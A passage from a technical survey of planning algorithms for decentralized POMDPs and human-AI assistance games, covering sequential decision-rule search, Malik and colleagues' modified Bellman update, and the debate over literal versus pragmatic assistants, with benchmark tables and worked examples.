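Because the two agents' rules depend on each other, the solver can't pick the best action for each history separately. To avoid listing every combination of rules, FB-HSVI and related solvers use a general optimization method such as mixed-integer linear programming, which searches over yes-or-no decisions under linear constraints. In the worst case, this still takes as much work as trying every combination.

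Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, split the choice up. Their planner picks agent 1's decision rule first and agent 2's second. The agents still act at the same moment, and agent 2 does not see what agent 1 does. Only the planning happens in turn, and it loses nothing, because the maximum over pairs of rules equals the maximum over agent 1's rules of the best that agent 2's rules can add:

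$$\max_{\delta_1, \delta_2} Q(\xi, \delta_1, \delta_2) = \max_{\delta_1} \max_{\delta_2} Q(\xi, \delta_1, \delta_2)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of using the two rules now and planning optimally afterward. RS-MAA* uses the same idea in tree search, and Peralez and colleagues extend it to dynamic programming over occupancy states.

The planner splits each real step into one planning step per agent. After it has chosen agent 1's rule, agent 1's action becomes part of the hidden state. No reward or observation arrives until the planner has chosen the last agent's rule, and then the environment moves on as usual. A problem with $n$ agents and horizon $T$ therefore becomes one with horizon $nT$. The optimal value is still piecewise linear and convex in the new occupancy states.

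The gain comes from the α-vectors, each of which fixes everything that happens after the current planning step, including the other agent's rule if the planner has not yet chosen it. The planner can therefore pick the best action separately for each of agent 1's histories. It does this for each stored α-vector and keeps the best result.

In the two-door game, one α-vector has agent 2 follow its signal. If agent 1's signal is "left", opening the left door adds 0.32 to the expected value and opening the right door adds 0.08, so agent 1 should open the left door. By symmetry, it should open the right door if its signal is "right", which brings the total to 0.64. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, agent 1 has eight histories and three actions, so each α-vector requires 24 comparisons.

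### What the polynomial claim means

Peralez and colleagues state that this lowers the cost of one such update from doubly exponential to polynomial. Their bound for the sequential version is about

$$|V|\, |S|^2 \left(|A||O|\right)^{\tau}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of stored α-vectors, $|S|$ the number of hidden states, $|A|$ the number of actions an agent has, $|O|$ the number of joint observations and $\tau$ the number of planning steps so far. This is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, but the occupancy state itself can grow exponentially with time, which is why $\tau$ is in the exponent. The improvement removes one of two exponentials, in keeping with the NEXP result for the problem as a whole.

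The number of α-vectors also matters. Suppose the only one stored for the two-door game has agent 2 always opening the left door. Agent 1's best action is then to open the left door after either signal, and the planner gets 0.50, as best-response search does from the same start. To guarantee 0.64, the planner needs an α-vector in which agent 2 follows its signal. In larger problems, a solver may need to store very many α-vectors to guarantee that the right one is among them.

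The algorithm that Peralez and colleagues test, oSARSA, stores only one α-vector per planning step. It relies on randomness to escape poor solutions. It sometimes replaces the best-looking decision rule with one from a simple policy: random actions, the policy for agents who see the state, or a policy that ignores all observations. It also sometimes accepts a change that lowers the value, though less often as the run goes on. The algorithm approaches the optimum if it runs forever, but it computes no upper bound, so someone who stops it after an hour can't tell how far the solution's value is below the optimum.

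### Results on the benchmarks

Peralez and colleagues ran two versions of oSARSA, one that chooses rules for one agent at a time and one that uses mixed-integer programming to choose all the agents' rules jointly. Each run had one processor core, 16 gigabytes of memory and one hour. The values below are the best of three runs, except those for FB-HSVI, which Peralez and colleagues took from earlier work where available. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns by trial and error and treats the others as part of the environment. GridSmall is a meeting problem on a 2 × 2 grid.

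| Problem | Horizon | oSARSA, in turn | oSARSA, together | FB-HSVI | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 20 | 30.37 | 30.37 | 28.75 | −14.61 |
| Tiger | 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 | −165.42 |
| Recycling | 100 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.78 | 308.72 |
| Channel | 100 | 90.76 | 90.76 | 90.76 | 90.20 |
| GridSmall | 100 | 78.37 | 78.31 | 75.92 | 47.79 |
| Grid3x3 | 100 | 94.35 | out of time | 94.24 | 94.32 |
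| BoxPushing | 10 | 224.26 | 219.19 | 223.74 | 223.48 |
| BoxPushing | 40 | 941.07 | 918.62 | 636.28 | 283.79 |
| BoxPushing | 100 | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | not available | 560.16 |
| Mars | 100 | 255.18 | out of time | 249.92 | 124.73 |

Choosing in turn won 13 of the 28 two-agent tests and tied the other 15. Most of the ties are on small problems where both versions probably find the optimum. The clear wins are on BoxPushing and Mars, which have more states.

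On the tiger problem at horizon 20, FB-HSVI's policy is worth 28.75, which is at least 1.62 below the optimum because a policy worth 30.37 exists. On BoxPushing at horizon 40, the shortfall is at least 304.79. FB-HSVI's guarantee of being within ε of the optimum applies only if the algorithm has had time to close the gap between its bounds, and on these problems the gap evidently remained too large for the bounds to be useful.

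Comparisons with solvers outside the table give mixed results. The Mars policy at horizon 100 has a higher value than the 253.9 that RS-CPI reached with three memory states, and it is within 4% of the upper bound of 265.7. On BoxPushing at the same horizon, PF-MAA* and RS-CPI, neither of which plans over full occupancy states, both found better policies, with values above 2,420.

The advantage of choosing in turn is clearer with larger teams, because the number of joint decision rules grows exponentially with the number of agents. All the results below are for horizon 10. The last column gives the better result from independent Q-learning and A2C, another reinforcement learning method.

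| Problem | Agents | oSARSA, in turn | oSARSA, together | Best learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 11.29 | out of time | −9.82 |
| Tiger | 5 | 2.41 | out of time | −126.62 |
| Recycling | 3 | 85.23 | 85.23 | 47.51 |
| Recycling | 5 | 133.84 | 133.84 | 74.50 |
| Recycling | 7 | 185.50 | out of time | 91.07 |
| GridSmall | 4 | 4.09 | out of time | 1.84 |

No optimum is available for most of these problems, but the results for the five-agent tiger problem can be checked against a simple policy. At horizon 4, the sequential version found a policy worth 3.84. The agents could use that policy twice in a row, ignoring in the second half everything they heard in the first (and swapping left and right if that helps). They would earn at least 7.68 over eight steps, whereas the policy that the sequential version found at horizon 8 was worth −5.43. At horizon 10, they could add two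 steps of listening, at a reward of −2 each, and earn 3.68, more than the 2.41 in the table. Choosing in turn makes five agents manageable, but an hour of search can still end far from the optimum.

### When one agent knows everything the other knows

So far, the planner has received no information while the agents act. If the agents share some of what they see, the planner can use whatever they all know. This is the common-information approach, which the review *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) credits to Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. In the version in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), an imaginary coordinator sees the common information and gives each agent a prescription, a map from its remaining private information to an action. The coordinator faces a POMDP in which it needs to track only the hidden state and the agents' private information,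 because the rest is common knowledge.

A planner that observes nothing is a coordinator for agents that share no information. If the agents share all their information, the coordinator's problem is an ordinary single-agent POMDP.

Problems in which one agent knows everything the other knows fall in between. Suppose agent 2 in the two-door game sees both signals, while agent 1 still sees only its own. Agent 1's signal is now common information. If it is "left", the coordinator tells both agents to open the left door, and they win with probability 0.8. They would do equally well by pooling both signals, although agent 1 has learned nothing new. Agent 2 doesn't need its own signal. The team benefits because agent 2 can predict which door agent 1 will open.

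One-sided information also makes the planner's choice easier. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) studies hierarchical teams, in which each agent knows everything that the agents below it know. For a single step with a fixed plan for the future, the planner can start with the least informed agent and choose an action for each thing that agent might know. It then moves to the next agent, who knows everything the previous agent knows. This turns the choice into a game tree without hidden information, which the planner can solve from the end backward. In the two-door game with one-sided information, agent 1 has four decision rules and agent 2 has 16, so there are 64 joint rules. The tree has only 16 end points. The difference grows quickly with the number of possible histories.

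The occupancy state also shrinks when one agent knows everything its partner knows. That agent can replace its own history with a belief about the hidden state, so the planner needs only a distribution over that agent's beliefs. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2024) lists this among several special cases, along with a simpler one in which the better-informed player sees the hidden state itself. That player has no uncertainty left to track, so the occupancy state becomes an ordinary belief over the hidden state.

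An assistance game has this form because the reward parameter θ is the only private information and the human holds it. The occupancy state therefore reduces to the assistant's belief about θ, which has one entry for each goal and does not grow with the horizon. In practice the match is only approximate, because a real assistant may have sensors whose readings the human never sees. The human could then no longer work out the assistant's belief, and the occupancy state would have to include the assistant's private observations.

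Even in the ideal case, the planner still has to choose a decision rule for the human that assigns an action to every goal. In a version of the cooking task with 20 recipes and four actions (three ingredients or nothing), there are about 1.1 trillion such rules at every step.

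## A Bellman update that uses the human's full information

The cooking task with 20 recipes has so many decision rules because the planner must fix the human's action for every recipe before it knows which one she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted this cost in 2016 in order to turn the assistance game into a POMDP. Their reduction uses the coordinator of the common-information approach, who does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator picks a decision rule for the human, $\delta: \Theta \to A^H$, together with an action $a^R$ for the assistant. The coordinator then sees the action that the rule prescribes for the human's actual goal and updates its belief:

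$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]$$

The last factor is 1 for goals under which the rule prescribes the observed action and 0 for all others. If the rule prescribes bread for a sandwich and a tomato for soup, observing bread shows that the human wants a sandwich. If it prescribes bread for both, both goals remain possible. What an action reveals about the goal depends on the whole rule, which is why the coordinator chooses a rule rather than a single action.

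This POMDP has only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. The difficulty is the number of choices per step:

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

With three actions for each player and six goals, this is $3^6 \times 3 = 2{,}187$, and each further goal triples it.

### Reading the human's choice from the assistant's plan

Malik and colleagues found in 2018 that the planner does not have to search over the human's decision rules at all. Their method works backwards like ordinary value iteration for POMDPs, but only over plans for the assistant. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a^R$ now and, for each action $a^H$ that the human may take, a further plan $v(a^H)$. The solver already has the α-vectors of these further plans from the previous round. Since the human knows both $s$ and θ, she can read off what each of her actions is worth under the plan:

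$$Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta)$$

A rational human takes the action with the highest value. The α-vector of the new plan is therefore

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma)$$

The reward here depends only on the state and the goal, as in the cooking task, where the players earn it for the finished meal.

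This update loses nothing compared with the coordinator's search. Once the assistant's plan is fixed, the coordinator wants the decision rule with the highest average value over the possible goals. Each term of that average involves the rule's entry for one goal only, so the coordinator can maximize the terms separately:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_H(s, \theta, \delta(\theta), \sigma) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma)$$

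The goals can be separated because a plan specifies only what the assistant does after each action. If the plan prescribes a tomato after bread, the assistant will prepare a tomato no matter who chose the bread or why. What bread reveals does depend on what the human would have done under the other goals, but this matters only when the solver compares plans, and it compares all the plans that could be optimal. Malik and colleagues' proof relies on the same point. The update never removes the human's best action, so the best plan that remains is optimal. Peralez and colleagues later used a similar separation for Dec-POMDPs in general, with an agent's local history in place of the goal.

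In the example with six goals, the planner now has three choices per step instead of 2,187. In general, the time and memory for one backward step fall by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

The number of plans still grows quickly, because each plan needs a continuation for every action the human might take. If $N$ plans survive one backward step, the next step builds $|A^R| \cdot N^{|A^H|}$ new ones. With three actions per player and no pruning, there are 3 plans for one step, 81 for two, about 1.6 million for three and about 10¹⁹ for four. This count does not depend on the number of goals, but more goals make the α-vectors longer and leave fewer plans that the solver can safely delete. Some growth is probably unavoidable. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete in general, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that in a repeated version of the game, no efficient algorithm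 can guarantee more than about 63% of the best achievable reward in the long run, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be equal.

### Sandwich or soup

The cooking task with two recipes is small enough to apply the update by hand. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. Suppose there are two steps and the assistant starts with meat. The table shows one possible plan for its second step and whether the human can still complete her meal (1) or not (0).

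| Human's first action | Assistant's second action | She wants a sandwich | She wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | Tomato | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The update takes the maximum of each column. Both maxima are 1, so the plan succeeds for either goal and no plan can be better. The solver checks eight numbers, whereas the coordinator would try this plan with 16 decision rules. The maxima also show how the human should act. If she wants a sandwich, she has to wait, because choosing bread would lead the assistant to add a tomato.

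Malik and colleagues found this behaviour in their solution. The human starts with a tomato if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, and they call the waiting pure signalling. Someone cooking alone would never wait, but here any ingredient that both recipes share could mislead the assistant. In a game this small, however, the signal matters less than the human leaving the meat and bread to the assistant. The assistant prepares bread next after either signal, and it could prepare meat and then bread without watching her. With more recipes, the assistant usually has to know which one she wants.

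The comparison is with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard method of inferring a person's goals from her behaviour, which assumes she acts as she would alone. In the IRL solution, a human who wants soup starts with any of the three ingredients at random, and one who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread at random. If the assistant sees bread, the probability of a sandwich is $\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$. With one step left, it has to guess and will be wrong 40% of the time. In tests with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the exact solution of the assistance game always produced the right meal, while the IRL solution failed up to half the time.

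It can also be worthwhile for the human to give up some immediate reward to teach the assistant her preferences. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human first makes two office supplies, and the assistant then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$. At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, so two staples earn her 1.02 and one item of each kind earns her 1.00. But if the assistant assumes she chose as she would on her own, it responds to two staples by making 90 more, for a total of 46.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, for a total of 51. With this assistant, she does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although on her own she would do so only at θ = 0.5.

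### Humans who make mistakes

The maximum in the update assumes that the human always finds her best action. Malik and colleagues replace it with a probability $\pi_H$ for each action, which may depend on the values of all her actions:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid Q_H)\, Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma)$$

A common choice is the Boltzmann model, $\pi_H \propto e^{\beta Q_H}$. At $\beta = 0$ the human acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. She still looks ahead to the assistant's responses, so she can teach the assistant.

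The optimality theorem covers only the version with the maximum, and it does not simply carry over. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and the human has two actions, a good one worth 1 and a mistake. If the assistant's plan after the mistake earns nothing, she makes the mistake about once in 22,000 times. If the plan earns 0.5, she loses less by making the mistake, so she makes it about once in 150 times, and the average value falls from 0.99995 to 0.997. A solver that deletes the plan that earns nothing, because it is never the best continuation, therefore loses the better overall plan. The loss is tiny here, but pruning is no longer guaranteed to keep the best plan.

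The earlier *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) also uses the Boltzmann model, but lets the human respond to the assistant's belief. This creates a circular dependency between the human's choice and the correct interpretation of it. The solver therefore searches, on a grid of possible beliefs, for a human policy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other at every step. Malik and colleagues avoid the circular dependency because their plans branch on actions instead of beliefs.

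Fisac and colleagues tested their solution on another cooking game, in which only the assistant can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one case, the human wants soup, but the assistant initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. An assistant that expects her to teach infers that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A literal assistant, which assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal, sees the same actions but fails to infer that she wants soup. The next table shows how often the team made the right meal with four recipes.

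| Human | Literal assistant, human not teaching | Assistant expects teaching, human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the human's actions are close to random, because the assistant can't tell her deliberate signals from her mistakes. In each row, the assistant has the correct model of the human, including her value of $\beta$. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested what happens without that knowledge and found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality harms the inference far more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she does not see the larger one further away. An assistant that applies the Boltzmann model concludes that the small reward is nearly as valuable to her as the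 larger one.

### How much larger the solvable games became

In 2018, Malik and colleagues compared two versions of exact value iteration, one with the standard update and one with the modified update. They ran both on cooking games with two ingredients, which gave each player three actions, using a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Recipes | Choices per step in the standard reduction | Standard update | Modified update |
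|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding ingredients increased the difficulty more than adding recipes did. This is expected from the number of plans, because each ingredient adds a human action on which every plan must branch. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard update had not finished after two hours.

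Larger games need approximate solvers, and the update fits into these as well. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) stores a limited set of beliefs and retains only the α-vectors that are best at one of them. In the adapted version, the solver computes the human's action values from the stored α-vectors at each backup. Malik and colleagues prove that its error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\, \varepsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

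where $\varepsilon_B$ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one. The memory-bounded solvers for Dec-POMDPs have no such guarantee. The bound is demanding, though. Two policies can never differ by more than $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon_B$ is below $1 - \gamma$, which is 0.05 for a discount factor of 0.95. Covering the beliefs that densely takes exponentially more points as the number of goals grows.

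Given one hour, both versions of PBVI reached the maximum value of 0.9025 on games with three and four ingredients. The standard version found no useful policy with five ingredients, while the adapted version still reached the maximum with seven. With four recipes, the adapted version reached 0.679, about three quarters of that maximum, and the standard version reached 0.451, about half.

The second adaptation changes POMCP, the Monte Carlo tree search that MC-JESP also uses. Wherever the human acts in the tree, the adapted search stores a separate average return for every pair of a goal and a human action. Each simulation draws a goal from the current belief and chooses the human's actions by the usual score, computed from only that goal's averages. The simulated human therefore learns to teach while the simulated assistant learns to respond. With enough simulations, the values converge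 to those of the optimal solution. The separate averages become a problem when there are very many goals, as in the Minecraft game, because few simulations will share a goal.

With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 simulations, the adapted search reached an average value of 0.631. Standard POMCP reached 0.429, and FV-POMCP, a tree search for teams whose members see each other's actions, reached 0.511. The reported spreads are wide (0.221, 0.183 and 0.124), so this result alone does not establish that the adapted search is better. With six or seven ingredients, only the adapted search solved the game within 30,000 simulations. The largest cooking game that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

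They found the same pattern in another task, in which a human and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover to rocks whose scientific value only the human knows. On a five-by-five grid with four rocks, the other two searches ran out of memory as soon as the rover could take more than one step per turn. The adapted search found the optimal policy for two steps per turn within two hours. These times are acceptable for planning in advance, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still consider such planning too slow for an assistant that must plan while it works.

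### When the human does not teach

A real person may not follow her half of an optimal joint policy, so Malik and colleagues also tested assistants with simulated humans who deviated from it. The human either taught the assistant or acted as if alone (the IRL assumption), and she was either rational or made Boltzmann mistakes. The table gives the proportion of correct meals with three ingredients and four recipes. Each column shows results for an assistant with a different model of the human.

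| Actual human | Expects rational teaching | Expects teaching with mistakes | Expects a rational human acting alone | Expects a human acting alone with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, makes mistakes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Acts alone, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Acts alone, makes mistakes | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

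The human's behaviour matters much more than the assistant's model. Averaged over the assistants, the team succeeds more than 90% of the time if she teaches, about 70% if she is rational but does not teach, and about 40% if she also makes mistakes. An assistant that expects no teaching can do just as well with a teacher, provided it assumes she is rational.

Small differences between the assistants mean little. In the third row, the assistant that expects a rational human acting alone has the correct model, so no other assistant should beat it. It scores 0.70 while another scores 0.74, a difference that must come from chance or from approximate solutions. The last row fits the theory better, since the assistant with the correct model succeeds in 48% of cases, while those that expect teaching succeed in 36% and 41%.

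Whether real people teach is a separate matter. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained to expect teaching and one trained with IRL. Each game had two steps and between two and five recipes. Over all games, the robot that expected teaching did better, but not significantly (p = 0.08). Its advantage was significant in games with five recipes, but there was no difference with fewer. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching.

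The study provides little evidence about untrained users, because ten participants had a technical background and the experimenters told everyone which robot was a "student" that expected teaching. However, many participants reported behaving much the same with both robots, and one said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This is some evidence that people teach without being asked, at least in a two-step game.

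### The risk of reading too much into an action

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) argues that an assistant is safer if it does not expect teaching. In its example, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is not teaching takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which expects no teaching, still assigns a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. A pragmatic robot, which expects teaching, rules this out, which is a mistake if grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

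Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared reward. The literal assistant is a best response to the literal human, the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal human does, and the pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic human. If $U$ is the team's expected reward, it follows that

$$U(\text{ped.}, \text{prag.}) \geq U(\text{ped.}, \text{lit.}) \geq U(\text{lit.}, \text{lit.}) \geq U(\text{lit.}, \text{prag.})$$

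where the human comes first in each pair. The second and fourth terms are the two possible mismatches. Missing a lesson is never worse than seeing a lesson where there is none.

They also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while the others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. A simulated robot then guessed from each person's path which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant.

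This last result contradicts the first inequality, so real teachers must differ from the pragmatic robot's model of a teacher. One difference is that not all of them teach, since the model was the better description of only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. The remaining difference comes from other deviations that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

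A human model that mixed teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted people's actions far better, but it did not improve the pragmatic robot's guesses either. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how a model that predicts behaviour worse can lead to better guesses about goals. Three people have goal A, of whom two give demonstration 1 and one gives demonstration 2. Six people have goal B, of whom two give demonstration 2 and four give demonstration 3. For people with goal B, an accurate model assigns demonstration 2 a probability of one third, and a poor model assigns it two thirds. Both models identify the goal correctly from demonstrations 1 and 3. If the robot initially considers both goals equally likely and then sees demonstration 2, it stays at even odds with the accurate model but gives B a probability of two thirds with the poor one. The poor model's estimate is the correct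 one here, because two of the three people who gave demonstration 2 have goal B.

The theorem does not imply that a literal assistant is always the better choice, because that depends on how many people teach. If a proportion $p$ of users teach, the pragmatic assistant is better when

$$p\,[U(\text{ped.}, \text{prag.}) - U(\text{ped.}, \text{lit.})] > (1-p)\,[U(\text{lit.}, \text{lit.}) - U(\text{lit.}, \text{prag.})]$$

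The simulations of Malik and colleagues give a rough estimate of when an assistant should expect teaching from humans who make mistakes. An assistant that correctly expects mistakes gains about 0.22 by also expecting teaching if the human teaches, and loses about 0.08 if she does not, so it should expect teaching if more than about a quarter of users teach. The gain disappears if the alternative is the literal assistant that assumes a rational human, because that assistant did equally well with teachers.

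The grid experiment also differs from an assistance game in that people gave a complete demonstration without seeing how the robot interpreted it. A person who works alongside an assistant can notice a misunderstanding and correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build on this in their reply to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, which gives her more influence over the outcome. In their block-building example, a literal assistant with a strong initial belief in the wrong shape builds that shape whatever she does, while a pragmatic one lets her correct it with a single block. The example has only two goals and a nearly perfectly rational human. An assistant that responds more strongly to deliberate signals also responds more strongly to accidental ones, so their argument does not remove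 the risk in the grass example.

Simulations provide further support for expecting teaching. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained artificial teachers and learners to stack blocks. Learning was faster when the teacher chose unambiguous demonstrations and the learner had practised inferring goals from its own behaviour, especially when demonstrations were few. However, both agents were programs designed to work together, and the dispute is about people who may not behave as the model assumes.

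How much an imperfect human model matters in general is still uncertain. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The main assumption, which Anca Dragan explains in her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, is that the logarithm of the probability of a person's action is a concave function of the reward parameters. Dragan, who co-authored both the modified update and the objection to pragmatic assistants, thinks this is probably nearly but not quite true of people, and she expects better human models to lead to better inferences.

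## Assistance games that can be solved in one round of best responses

Planning for an assistance game is slow mainly because the solver must plan for everything the assistant might still learn about the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which a single human action can reveal the whole goal. At each time step, the human acts first, and the assistant sees her action before it responds. For these games, their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR), finds an optimal joint policy in one round of best responses.

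### A shortcut that is usually too optimistic

The method starts from what the team could earn if the assistant knew the goal too. The game would then be an ordinary MDP in which one decision-maker picks both actions. If $V^O(s;\theta)$ is the optimal value of this MDP, a pair of actions is worth

$$Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R) \left[R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma V^O(s'; \theta)\right]$$

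The assistant averages these values over its belief about θ and takes the action with the highest average. It therefore plans as if it will know the goal from the next step on.

In POMDPs this shortcut is called QMDP. It gives an upper bound on the true value and, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, never favours an action for the information it brings. Suppose an agent can pay a small fee to look behind a door before choosing one. Under QMDP it never pays, because it expects to know the answer at the next step anyway. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes this assumption as crude, but QMDP is exact if the uncertainty does vanish after one step.

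### Four models of the players

To interpret the human's action, the assistant simulates a short chain of players, each of whom anticipates the one before:

1. A solitary human works towards her goal as if the assistant did not exist. She takes each action with a probability $\pi_0$ proportional to $e^{\beta_H Q_0}$, where $Q_0$ is the action's value to someone working alone.
2. A literal assistant expects the solitary human. It updates its belief to $b_1(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_0(a^H \mid s; \theta)$ and chooses its response with a probability $\pi_1$ that rises with the average of $Q^O$ under this belief. A parameter $\beta_R$ sets how rarely it makes mistakes.
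3. A teaching human anticipates the literal assistant. To her, an action is worth $Q_2(a^H; \theta) = \sum_{a^R} \pi_1(a^R \mid a^H)\, Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and she chooses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta_H Q_2}$.
4. A pragmatic assistant expects the teaching human. It applies Bayes' rule with her probabilities and takes the best response.

Only the pragmatic assistant acts in the real environment. The other three exist in its calculations.

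The first three models come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who also tested the teaching human in simulation. She steered a robot across a grid to show it which places were valuable, and the robot then acted alone. An expert who maximized her own reward went to the best place and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the other valuable area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's.

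### The ceiling on literal inference

Suppose the human takes an action that would be optimal under two goals for someone working alone. Under her true goal, to which the assistant assigns probability $b$, there are $k$ optimal actions. Under the other goal there are $m$, with $m \geq k$. A perfectly rational solitary human picks at random among her optimal actions, so she takes this one with probability $1/k$ under the true goal and $1/m$ under the other. The literal assistant's new belief in the true goal is then

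$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m} = \frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

This quantity, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the inference ceiling, is below 1 unless the assistant was already certain. If $k = m$, the assistant learns nothing.

In their example, the players build one of two Tetris shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong block.

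A human who wants the low shape has one correct action ($k = 1$), and one who wants the tall shape has two ($m = 2$). Suppose she wants the low shape and the assistant believes this with probability 0.30. If she places a block at the side, its belief rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts a block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, it becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. She therefore can't get the low shape whatever she does, and the same is true at every initial belief below 1/3, because the ceiling on the assistant's belief is then below one half.

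The formula describes the limit of perfect rationality. In the block game, a human who makes mistakes conveys even less, but in other games some noise helps. Suppose one action is worth 1 under both goals, and the alternative is worth 0 under goal A and 0.99 under goal B. A perfectly rational human takes the first action under either goal, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal from seeing it. With $\beta_H = 5$, she takes it 99% of the time under A and 51% under B, so an assistant that starts at even odds and sees her take it can raise its belief in A to 0.66. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar effect in the grid task, where the robot lost least when it expected moderate noise, because many reward functions lead a perfect demonstrator along the same path.

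### How the pragmatic assistant gets past it

The teaching human breaks the tie between the two actions that suit the tall shape. The table shows her options when the assistant's initial belief in the low shape is 0.30 and $\beta_R = 1$. The literal assistant's beliefs are calculated for a perfectly rational human.

| Human's block | Literal assistant then places its block at the side | Value if she wants the low shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
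|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 46% | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| On top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If she wants the tall shape, she now prefers to place her block on top, because the assistant is then certain of her goal and responds correctly 88% of the time instead of 54%. If she wants the low shape, she still prefers the side, so a block at the side now signals the low shape. As $\beta_H$ grows, the pragmatic assistant's belief in the low shape after this signal approaches 1 for any prior above 0, and the assistant places its own block at the side.

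The argument depends on the imagined literal assistant making occasional mistakes. If it never made mistakes, it would build the tall shape after either action at any initial belief below 1/3. The teaching human would have no reason to prefer one action to the other, so the choice of action would no longer be a signal.

### Action-separability

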